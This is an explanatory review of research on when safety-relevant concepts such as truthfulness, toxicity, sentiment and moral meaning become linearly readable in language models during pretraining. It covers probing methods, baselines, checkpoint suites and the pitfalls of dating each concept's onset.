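# The order in which safety-relevant concepts become linearly represented during pretraining

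## What is a linear representation, and how is one followed through a training run?

A linear representation encodes a concept as a direction in the space of a neural network's internal activations. Researchers have found such directions in language models for sentiment, gender, truthfulness, harmful behaviour and many other concepts, and use them to detect what a text contains and to change what a model writes. Many of these directions form during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Some developers publish copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, so outsiders can work out when each direction appears and in what order. The order matters for AI safety because a developer can monitor or suppress a trait through its direction only once that direction exists.

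### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, the model processes real text, and its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, and 0.11 if it was 0.9. After each batch of text, an optimiser makes one update, called a step, to the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to lower the loss. The text isn't labelled as cheerful or cruel, so any direction for cheer or cruelty is a by-product of predicting text.

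Between the input and the prediction stands a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then computes a new vector from the current one and from those of earlier tokens, and adds the result to what was there:

h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + the layer's output

This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with seven billion weights, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Every token therefore has 32 successive activations, each a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

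After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the activation h with a stored vector u for each token in the vocabulary, multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "good" and "bad" equals h · (u_good − u_bad). The model's preference for one word over another at the last layer is therefore always the dot product of h with a fixed direction. The architecture doesn't guarantee that concepts have directions in the middle layers, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warn against applying theorems about the last layer to them. Researchers have to test by experiment whether a concept has a direction there.

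### The hypothesis

The idea is older than today's models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of network, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction encoded gender. Such regularities depend heavily on the test used to find them. For example, GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and under 30% in a larger one. The current name, the linear representation hypothesis, spread after Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

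The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which every feature a network uses has a direction, and a weak form, in which some do. The strong form has been refuted, since some models represent the days of the week on a circle and others represent numbers along a spiral. The weak form is so loose that hardly any experiment could refute it. Park and colleagues (2024) gave a more exact version for concepts that come in opposed pairs, such as male and female. In their version, the differences between the members of each pair share one subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

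Lee and colleagues conclude that calling a feature linear has a definite meaning only for a given model, place in that model, definition of the feature and dataset. Their best example is a network that Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied, trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The network did represent the discs linearly, but relative to the player to move rather than by colour. A date for when a concept becomes linearly represented therefore also applies only to a particular model, place in that model, definition and dataset.

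### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a network's activations consist of only two numbers, and we have four short reviews that form two minimal pairs. The two texts in a minimal pair differ only in the words that decide the label.

| Text | Label | Activation | Dot product with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was excellent | positive | (5, 2) | 9 |
| The film was lovely | positive | (2, 5) | 12 |
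| The soup was terrible | negative | (4, 0) | 4 |
| The film was dull | negative | (1, 3) | 7 |

No cut-off on the first number alone separates the labels, since the positive texts have 5 and 2 and the negative ones 4 and 1. The second number fails in the same way. A combination of the two succeeds. The simplest method for finding one is the difference of means:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

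The positive mean is (3.5, 3.5) and the negative mean is (2.5, 1.5), so v = (1, 2). The last column shows the dot product of each activation with v, which gives its position along that direction. (Dividing by the length of v, about 2.24, would give the projection itself and leave the ranking unchanged.) The positive texts score 10.5 on average and the negative ones 5.5. A threshold of 8, halfway between, sorts all four correctly. A new text with activation (3, 4) scores 11 and counts as positive.

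The pairing matters because films score three points higher than soups, whatever the verdict. If the researcher had collected only the praised film and the bad soup, the difference would have been (−2, 5), which mixes sentiment with topic and would have misclassified both of the remaining reviews.

### Probes, AUROC and steering

A linear probe finds its direction by training. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

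where w is a vector of weights, b a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the label is positive. Training adjusts w and b until the estimates fit the labelled examples as well as possible. With w = (1, 2) and b = −8, the probe reproduces the threshold above and gives the excellent soup a probability of 0.73.

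For OLMo 3 7B, a probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred sentences. Success on the training examples is therefore weak evidence that a concept is readable, and the concept counts as readable only if the probe also detects it in examples outside the training set. Even then, a high score can come from something other than the concept, such as words that often accompany it.

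Since a text has many tokens, researchers must also choose which activation to use. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, averages the activations of all tokens in a sentence. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, use only the last token's activation. They train on 80% of each dataset and test on the other 20%, fitting a new probe for each of 32 layers at each of 360 checkpoints (saved copies of the model), or 11,520 probes per dataset. Each checkpoint needs new probes because a concept's direction can change as the weights change, so a probe from one checkpoint may fail at the next even if the model still represents the concept.

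Accuracy, the share of correct answers, depends on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require one. It is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three positive texts score 12, 9 and 6, and two negative texts score 7 and 4. The positive text scores higher in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs, all except 6 and 7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with an AUROC of 1 can still classify badly if its threshold is in the wrong place.

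Steering uses a direction to intervene on the model. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + c v

The number c sets the strength of the push. In the example, adding v once to the terrible soup moves it from (4, 0) to (5, 2), the position of the excellent soup. In real models, Qian and colleagues found that a stronger push against toxic language lowered the share of toxic output but also made the text more repetitive and nonsensical. So a concept counts as steerable only if the output changes as intended and stays coherent.

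Comparing checkpoints brings a further difficulty, since the typical length of an activation changes a great deal during training, above all near the start. A fixed push could be overwhelming at one checkpoint and negligible at another. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, correct for this with

h′ = h + c μ v/‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and μ the average length of activations at that layer of the model they are steering. At c = 0.5 the push is always half as long as a typical activation.

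To follow a concept through training, a researcher repeats the same measurement on the same texts at successive checkpoints. The onset is the first checkpoint at which a chosen measure passes a chosen threshold. Reblitz-Richardson defines it as the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy, averaged over all layers, reaches 0.70.

### The stages of training

Pretraining uses nearly all of the data. The 7B version of OLMo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality material, and then 50 billion tokens of training on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had no separate training as an assistant. However, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data, so a direction that first appears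 in midtraining may be partly due to assistant-like text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. OLMo 3 then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers to tasks such as mathematics problems.

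### The open checkpoint suites

Few developers release weights from partway through training, so research on the order of concepts rests on a handful of model families. The oldest in wide use is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order, then trained each size again on a copy of the text with near-duplicates removed. They saved the untrained network, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step, for 154 checkpoints per model. They also published a tool that reconstructs every batch, so a researcher can count how often a word had appeared in a model's training data by any checkpoint. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes later additions: a smaller model with 14 million parameters (weights), and nine extra training runs from different random starting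 points. The extra runs help to show whether a concept's onset is stable or varies from run to run.

Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is few by later standards. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, trained a model called Amber at the trillion-token scale. They shuffled its data, cut it into 360 equal chunks and saved one checkpoint per chunk. The run had faults that matter for fine comparisons. The team saved early checkpoints at reduced numerical precision, and it skipped four chunks on which the loss stopped being a valid number, repeating the first four chunks to fill the gap.

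Their second model, CrystalCoder, which a later report calls *Crystal* (2024), has 143 checkpoints over 1.38 trillion tokens, or one per 9.7 billion on average. It was trained on 345 billion tokens of general text, then 927 billion of text and code, then 110 billion of mostly Python and web code. If a concept appears near either change in data, the cause could be the new data as much as the amount of training.

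Ai2's OLMo 2 family includes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The 7B and 13B models were trained on up to 5 trillion tokens and the 32B model on up to 6 trillion, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page. The technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), announces the release of their checkpoints. The most useful release for studying order is a separate one for the 1B model, with 37 checkpoints that cover only the beginning of the run. OLMo 3 has checkpoints from throughout its run. Apertus, a multilingual model with different data and a different tokenizer, allows a comparison outside the OLMo family, though its checkpoints are much further apart.

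| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Spacing of checkpoints | First checkpoint after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 300B | doubling up to step 512, then 2.1B tokens | 2.1M tokens |
| Amber | 6.7B | 1.26T | 3.5B tokens | 3.5B tokens (0.28% of the run) |
| OLMo 2 1B, early release | 1B | first 76B only | 2.1B tokens | 2.1B tokens |
| OLMo 3 7B | 7B | 5.93T | 4.2B tokens | 4.2B tokens (0.07%) |
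| Apertus 8B | 8B | 15T | 210B tokens | 210B tokens (1.4%) |

### Steps, tokens and the first checkpoint

Developers usually label checkpoints by step, and a step covers different amounts of text in different models. The conversion is

tokens seen = steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

One step of Pythia covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. One step of OLMo 3 7B covers 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 4,194,304 tokens, and the 32B version uses twice as many tokens per step. By step 5,000, Pythia has trained on 10.5 billion tokens, OLMo 3 7B on 21 billion, and OLMo 3 32B on 42 billion. The number of tokens per step can also change within a run, as when OLMo 3 7B halves its batch size for midtraining.

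The same arithmetic resolves a disagreement about the length of the OLMo 3 run. Reblitz-Richardson puts 1.4 million steps of the 7B model at about 10 trillion tokens. Multiplying those steps by the batch size that Ettinger and colleagues report gives 5.9 trillion, which matches their total. Calculating percentages of the run from the larger figure would make concepts seem to form earlier than they did.

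Comparing model suites by percentage of pretraining completed is misleading, even when the totals are right. Thirteen billion tokens is 0.22% of pretraining for OLMo 3 7B, 4.3% for Pythia and less than 0.1% for Apertus. Token counts are a better common scale, but still imperfect because the models also differ in size, data and learning rate. For example, OLMo 3 raises its learning rate from zero over the first 2,000 steps, so its first two checkpoints, at 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, fall within this warm-up.

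The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely an onset can be dated. If a probe fails at 4.2 billion tokens and succeeds at 8.4 billion, the concept passed the threshold somewhere in between. If the probe already succeeds at the first checkpoint, the onset could have come at any earlier point. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran into this limit with directions for character traits such as malice. In OLMo 3, the earliest directions they could extract came at about 13 billion tokens. In Apertus, they found directions at the first checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, sixteen times as much text. The two results are compatible, but the Apertus checkpoints alone could not have shown whether the onset came at 13 billion tokens or 200 billion.

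The extraction method can limit how early a direction is detected, even when earlier checkpoints are available. The same team builds its directions from text that each checkpoint generates, and discards incoherent passages. This procedure can't detect a direction that forms before the model can write usable sentences, so the team treats its dates as the latest plausible ones. Probes on ready-made sentences don't require the model to write, so they can be used even on an untrained network. Pythia and the early OLMo 2 release both include an untrained checkpoint, at step 0, which can be used to measure the score a probe reaches before the model has learned anything.

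## When can a concept be said to have emerged?

### The first broad survey

In 2024, Qian and colleagues made the first broad survey of safety-relevant concepts during pretraining. They used linear probes to track five concepts, which they group under trustworthiness, through Amber's pretraining. Each dataset had about as many positive as negative examples, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Concept | Source of the sentences | What the probe has to tell apart |
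|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | true and false answers to 817 questions |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen | toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups |
| Privacy | ConfAIde, plus texts written by GPT-4 | texts that do and don't violate someone's privacy |
| Fairness | StereoSet | sentences with and without a stereotype |
| Robustness | SST-2 | original sentences and copies with the case of some letters changed |

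For all five concepts, accuracy rose early and then fluctuated for the rest of training, with higher scores in the middle layers. This is good evidence that something in each dataset becomes readable early, but it gives little basis for ranking the concepts, because the five curves have the same broad shape and the datasets differ in difficulty. Some labels are also poor proxies for their concepts. The robustness probe, for example, only has to detect odd capital letters, and the paper gives the share of altered letters as 5% in the main text and 20% in the appendix. Altering more letters makes the task easier, which can make the concept appear to emerge earlier.

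The team also tested whether a direction from the middle of pretraining could change a finished model. At the halfway checkpoint, after about 630 billion tokens, they computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. They added it to the activations of AmberChat, a version of Amber tuned to follow instructions. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged AmberChat's answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Steering with the halfway direction raised the score from 0.373 to 0.684, and steering with a direction from AmberChat itself raised it to 0.662. However, steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 36.6% to 33.6%, and accuracy at recognising stereotypes from 53.8% to 50.0%. The halfway checkpoint contained a direction that worked in AmberChat, but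 the comparison doesn't show when that direction first appeared, because it uses a single checkpoint from long after the early rise.

The findings held in a second model, the original OLMo 7B. Middle-layer probes again did well early in the first 60 checkpoints. A direction from checkpoint 279 raised the TruthfulQA score of the instruction-tuned version from 0.458 to 0.646.

### Fitting and compression

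Qian and colleagues also claimed that pretraining has two phases. They wanted to measure mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let T be the activations at some layer, X the activations at the first layer, and Y the labels. I(T, X) then describes how much of the input a layer retains, and I(T, Y) how much it reveals about the concept. Both are hard to compute for vectors of thousands of numbers, so the team used a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

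HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

Here n is the number of sentences. K contains the similarity of each pair of sentences in one representation, and L contains the same for the other. H subtracts the averages, and tr sums the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The value is high when sentences that are close together in one representation are also close together in the other.

In the first and much shorter phase, "fitting", both I(T, X) and I(T, Y) rose. In the second, "compression", I(T, X) fell while I(T, Y) kept rising, as if the model were discarding details of the input that were irrelevant to the label. The released checkpoints showed only compression. Because earlier work on smaller networks had reported both phases, the team restarted training from random weights on the data for the first checkpoint and saved the model more often. They found the fitting phase within the first 3.5 billion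 tokens.

The evidence for two phases is suggestive at best. The evidence for the fitting phase comes from a partial re-run, not the original model. HSIC also depends on a constant that sets how close two activations must be to count as similar. Activations change in length during training, so part of the curve may reflect their length. The re-run does show how much can happen before the first released checkpoint.

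### Saturation

Probe accuracy quickly approaches its maximum of 1 on easy datasets. In the early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to tell sentences with a morally loaded verb from neutral ones. Accuracy reached about 0.95 by step 4,000 (8.4 billion tokens) and stayed there for the remaining 32,000 steps, so Reblitz-Richardson proposed a measure based on noise instead.

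The problem is worse in a code model. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) tracked elements of Python through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B. A probe had to distinguish, for example, the word "for" at the start of a loop from the same word inside a comment or a name. Across 164 such elements, median accuracy was 0.653 in the untrained network, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint (4.2 billion tokens) and 0.999 at the end of training (two trillion tokens). Nearly all the elements had become readable before the first trained checkpoint, so accuracy couldn't show the order in which they did.

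### The choice of threshold

The onset of a concept depends on the threshold, and so can the order of two concepts. Suppose that probes for insults and for sarcasm reach these accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| Tokens seen (billions) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Sarcasm | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

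At a threshold of 0.7, insults emerge at 2 billion tokens and sarcasm at 8 billion. At 0.9, sarcasm still emerges at 8 billion, but insults don't emerge until 64 billion. Both orders are correct. Insults become partly readable before sarcasm does, perhaps because a few rude words are enough to identify many of them, but they take longer to become reliably readable.

To avoid choosing a fixed accuracy threshold, onset could be defined as the point where a probe's accuracy has risen halfway from its starting value to its final one. That point is 0.755 for insults and 0.73 for sarcasm, which puts their onsets at 4 and 8 billion tokens. But this rule would also assign an onset to a concept whose probe accuracy rose only from 0.50 to 0.54, even though that probe can barely detect the concept.

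Real curves raise the same difficulty. Reblitz-Richardson tracked four concepts, and probe accuracy for two of them, grammar and moral meaning that depends on several words together, levels off near 0.77. With a threshold of 0.9, neither would have an onset in the 76 billion tokens covered. The low ceiling could be a limit of the model or of the probe, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

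### Layers, tokens and labels

Averaging accuracy over layers can hide a concept that is represented in only a few of them. If 4 of 16 layers score 0.95 and the other 12 are at chance, the mean is 0.61, below a threshold of 0.70. Using the best layer's score can instead overstate accuracy. With 80 test sentences, the accuracy of a probe that has learned nothing has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. The best of 32 such probes would score about 0.62 on average if their errors were independent. A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring accuracy on another.

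The date of emergence also depends on the position of the activation, because probes on averaged activations and probes on the last token test for somewhat different abilities. An average over all tokens includes the activation of the loaded word itself, so a probe may need little more than that word's identity. A probe on the last token can succeed only if the model has carried the information forward through its layers, which it may learn to do only later.

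The number of labels also affects the date, because a probe with few training examples finds a poor direction even if a good one exists. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes with 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training examples each. The study therefore refits them on random resamples of the examples to see whether the direction stays the same. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training data well, but 426 of them collapsed on new examples. (These were small neural networks, which overfit more easily than linear probes.)

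Even a well-designed probe can date a concept's onset only approximately. For moral meaning spread over several words, Reblitz-Richardson divided the same 200 pairs into training and test sets in four ways. Two of the splits put the onset at step 4,000 (8.4 billion tokens), and the other two put it at step 7,000 (14.7 billion tokens). Two concepts whose onsets are a few thousand steps apart in a single split may therefore have emerged at the same time.

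### Words that give the label away

The lexical floor is the accuracy a classifier reaches from word counts alone, without the language model. It measures how accurate a probe could be by relying only on words that tend to appear with a label.

For the four datasets in Reblitz-Richardson's study, the floor is 0.86 for morally loaded words, 0.80 for sentiment, 0.63 for moral meaning spread over several words and 0.59 for grammar. The onset threshold of 0.70 is below the first two floors, so a probe could pass it on those datasets by detecting which words are present. The concepts also pass the threshold in the order of their floors, highest first, so the apparent order of learning could reflect how easily each dataset can be classified from its words alone.

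Minimal pairs solve only part of this problem. They remove shortcuts such as topic, but the labels then depend entirely on the words that differ within each pair, and a classifier can learn those words if they recur in other pairs. Both sentences in a pair must also go into the same split, training or test, because otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of the probe's training sentences.

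A probe can score above a word-counting baseline even if the model does not combine words into a meaning. A word counter that has learned "betrayed" cannot generalise to "deceived", but a language model may give the two words similar activations, so a probe trained on one can recognise the other. The probe then beats the baseline using only information about single words.

### Control tasks

A different worry is that the probe learns the task by itself, using the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. Their real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. The random labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can learn them only by memorising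 words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on activations from the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The neural network could have achieved its similar score on the real task largely by memorising, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

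Selectivity can also reverse a comparison, as it did when Hewitt and Liang applied linear probes to different parts of ELMo. The first row below is a version of ELMo with trained word vectors but untrained layers above them.

| Source of the activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| First trained layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
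| Second trained layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The second layer has lower accuracy than the first and barely higher accuracy than the untrained baseline. But it has the highest selectivity of the three, because a probe there gets less help from word identity. Similarly, accuracy might stay level across checkpoints while the probe comes to rely less on single words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random labels make them quite unlike natural language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task but has only one label in the control, so the best solution to the control is pure memorisation. Selectivity therefore compares two different kinds of task, so its size has no simple interpretation.

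A control task also has to match the shortcut available in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations from successive points in a model's written reasoning, where position alone helps predict the label. One of its controls therefore gives every activation at a given position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

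### Transfer to new datasets

A probe may also rely on quirks of one dataset that don't involve individual words. Testing it on other datasets can reveal this. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA using activations from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Its accuracy was 82.3% on new TruthfulQA examples but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets. The accuracy of a difference-of-means direction fell from 77.1% to 50.7%, which is close to chance.

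This result weakens the evidence from Amber's truthfulness curve, since Qian and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same dataset, TruthfulQA. The curve may show when the typical features of TruthfulQA answers become readable rather than when truth does. More TruthfulQA labels would not help much. Liu, Chen and colleagues improved transfer by training on more than 40 datasets, and an average of ten examples from each was enough for good results.

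Testing whether a probe transfers to new types of sentence can also change the step at which a concept seems to emerge. The dataset for moral meaning spread over several words has four types of sentence, and the words that decide the label barely overlap between types. When Reblitz-Richardson trained on three types and tested on the fourth, accuracy passed 0.70 by step 3,000, compared with step 5,000 for the ordinary probe. The transfer test gave the earlier date even though it is harder, probably at least partly because the ordinary figure is an average over all 16 layers, including weak ones.

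### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network has random weights, but its activations still carry information about the text. Each token starts with its own random vector, so different words produce different activations. The average over a sentence is then a scrambled version of its word counts, and a linear probe can partly recover those counts. A probe score above 50% therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything from training.

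*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper proposes comparing a trained network with many random copies. If B copies go through the same analysis, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

When a test compares probes on a trained model with probes on random copies of it, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. The test was run on sentiment in film reviews, using 100 random copies of BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on the trained model beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. The baseline would matter just as much for dating when a concept emerges. Wilam also probed the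 units inside each layer of OpenCoder, where median accuracy was 0.802 before any training, so with a threshold of 0.70 the typical Python element would have "emerged" at step 0. Probes for harm also score high in an untrained OLMo 3.

Probes for truth give the opposite result. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about classes of animals. The AUROCs were 0.50 for logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, 0.52 for a small neural network and 0.58 for the difference of means. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0. The probes therefore couldn't have constructed the distinction by themselves.

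Two features of the experiment may explain the contrast with BERT. The truth of a statement about an animal's class depends on the combination of words, so word counts help little. The probes also used only the last token, which in an untrained network preserves less of the sentence than an average over tokens does. The control covers one topic and one layer, and it uses a single set of random weights, so it can't show how much the scores vary by chance. It supports the claim that training created the distinction between true and false for those statements, but it doesn't show that the direction separates true from false statements in general. Bao and colleagues ran a stricter test, training probes on affirmative statements and testing them on negated ones, and found that Llama 2 7B failed on all six topics.

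A model with all its weights randomised shows what the architecture and the text provide on their own. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the layers above them shows what those layers add. The step-0 checkpoint is the most direct baseline for dating a concept's emergence.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can decode information from a model's activations that the model itself may not use. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examines questions with six candidate answers that Pythia-1.4B got wrong. In some of these errors, a probe picked the correct answer even though the model gave it less than a one-in-six probability. The number of such cases rose from 64 to 147 over pretraining. The information had become easier to read from the activations, but the model's output didn't reflect it in the expected way.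 However, the probed layer could differ between checkpoints, and the data don't show whether the same questions were involved each time.

Removing part of a network tests more directly whether the network uses a concept. In OpenCoder, Wilam identified the neurons (individual units inside the layers) that respond most to each of 16 Python elements and set them to zero, testing at points where grammar fixes the next token. At 4.2 billion tokens, this raised the loss by a median of 0.06 more than removing the same number of random neurons. The difference grew to 0.25 at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training. Probes were already almost perfectly accurate at 4.2 billion tokens, so they could detect the elements long before those neurons had their full effect on predictions.

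Steering is also an intervention, but its result applies only to the model being steered. In the TruthfulQA experiment, AmberChat responded to a direction taken from the halfway checkpoint, which does not show whether the halfway checkpoint used that direction itself.

### Checks for a credible onset

A study that dates a concept should meet these conditions:

1. The researcher fixes the layer, the token position and the number of labels before looking at the test results.
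2. The probe beats the lexical floor, a control task suited to the data, and untrained networks of the same architecture, as well as guessing.
3. It also works on a different dataset, or at least on a type of sentence absent from its training data.
4. The score stays above the threshold at later checkpoints, and the onset is similar for other splits of the data and, where they exist, other training runs.
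5. Any claim about the order of two concepts holds at several thresholds, and the full curves are available.
6. The date is a range, from the last checkpoint that fails to the first that passes.
7. A claim that the model uses the concept rests on an intervention at that same checkpoint.

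## In what order do sentiment, moral meaning and grammar become readable?

Reblitz-Richardson's study of early OLMo 2 1B checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, gives the finest-grained published order. The study used four sets of minimal pairs. The onsets below use its threshold of 0.70 for mean accuracy over all layers.

| Concept | What differs within a pair | Lexical floor | Onset | Plateau |
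|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | one verb, such as "betrayed" or "greeted" | 0.86 | step 1,000 (2.1B tokens) | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | one adjective, positive or negative | 0.80 | step 2,000 (4.2B) | 0.98 |
| Moral meaning in context | a milder word, as in "She lied to her parents to protect [or humiliate] her younger brother" | 0.63 | step 5,000 (10.5B) | 0.77 |
| Grammar | whether the sentence is well formed | 0.59 | step 6,000 (12.6B) | 0.77 |

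Loaded words and sentiment became readable before grammar and moral meaning in context. The order within each pair is much less certain. Loaded words became readable only one checkpoint before sentiment, and each result comes from a single split of the data. Moral meaning in context became readable before grammar on average, but after it in two of the four splits.

Reblitz-Richardson also describes the curves for loaded words and sentiment as rising in a step and the other two as rising gradually. The figures for loaded words fit this description loosely at best. Mean accuracy rose from 0.59 in the untrained network to 0.73 at step 1,000 and 0.94 at step 4,000, which took about as long as the 3,000 to 5,000 steps that the gradual curves needed to cross the threshold.

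The study also reports a finer order among moral themes, but the evidence for it is weak. The 240 pairs of loaded and neutral verbs cover six themes from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgement to a few basic psychological concerns. Probes for authority reached 100% accuracy at step 1,000, those for care and fairness at step 2,000, and those for loyalty, sanctity and liberty at step 3,000. But every reported score is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests only 16 test sentences per theme. On a test of that size, care was two sentences behind authority at step 1,000. Each score is also the highest from 16 layers. If their errors were independent, the best of 16 probes guessing at random would average about 72% on such a test, and the untrained network scored between 63% and 75%.

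### What remains after the lexical floors

The onsets follow the same order as the lexical floors, which would happen by chance only one time in 24 if the two were unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson therefore doesn't rely on timing alone.

At the plateau, the probes beat word counts by 10 points for loaded words, 18 for sentiment, 14 for moral meaning in context and 18 for grammar. By this measure, the concepts with late onsets gain about as much as the early ones. Loaded words may also not be the first concept on which probes beat word counts. At step 1,000 their probe's accuracy was 0.73, well below the 0.86 that word counts achieve, and it passed that level sometime between then and step 4,000. For moral meaning in context, a probe was already beating word counts by step 2,000 in a test on unseen types of sentence.

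Reblitz-Richardson describes three further controls for the loaded-word probe: holding out every pair that contains a given verb, testing the probe on paraphrases, and building pairs in which surface cues such as sentence length no longer match the label. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that these would take four to six hours of computing, but hadn't run them. The onset at step 1,000 therefore shows when a particular set of loaded verbs becomes separable from neutral ones, but not whether the probe would work on a loaded verb missing from its training data.

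### Moral meaning in unseen constructions

The dataset for moral meaning in context provides the best evidence that something beyond vocabulary emerges. It contains 50 pairs of each of four types.

| Type | Sample contrast | Lexical floor |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | lying to one's parents to "protect" or "humiliate" a brother | 0.64 |
| Target | giving the last loaf to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger | 0.59 |
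| Consequence | keeping a secret to keep a sister "safe" or "hurt" | 0.61 |
| Role reversal | accepting a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner | 0.57 |

In the transfer test, which holds out each type in turn, mean accuracy was 0.55 in the untrained network, 0.67 at step 2,000, 0.78 at step 5,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000 (19 billion tokens). It had risen only to 0.83 at step 36,000. A classifier using word counts scored 0.60 on the same test. In the finished model, accuracy was 0.85 on unseen types, almost the same as on familiar ones (0.86 at the best layer). The plateau of 0.77 comes partly from averaging over weak layers and isn't a hard limit of linear probes, since the best layer reaches 0.86.

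Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral meaning from context. The test rules out a probe that memorises particular words, but not one that detects how pleasant a word is. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all pleasanter than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty", so a direction for pleasantness could transfer between these types without combining words.

Two findings count against this simpler explanation. In the published samples of the target type, the less pleasant word marks the moral sentence, as with the hungry stranger, yet accuracy in the finished model was at least 0.80 on every type. The most accurate probes also settled in layers 8 to 10, after several layers in which the model can combine words. Running the same test on the word vectors at the bottom of the network, before the model combines any words, would check the explanation directly.

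### Sentiment directions

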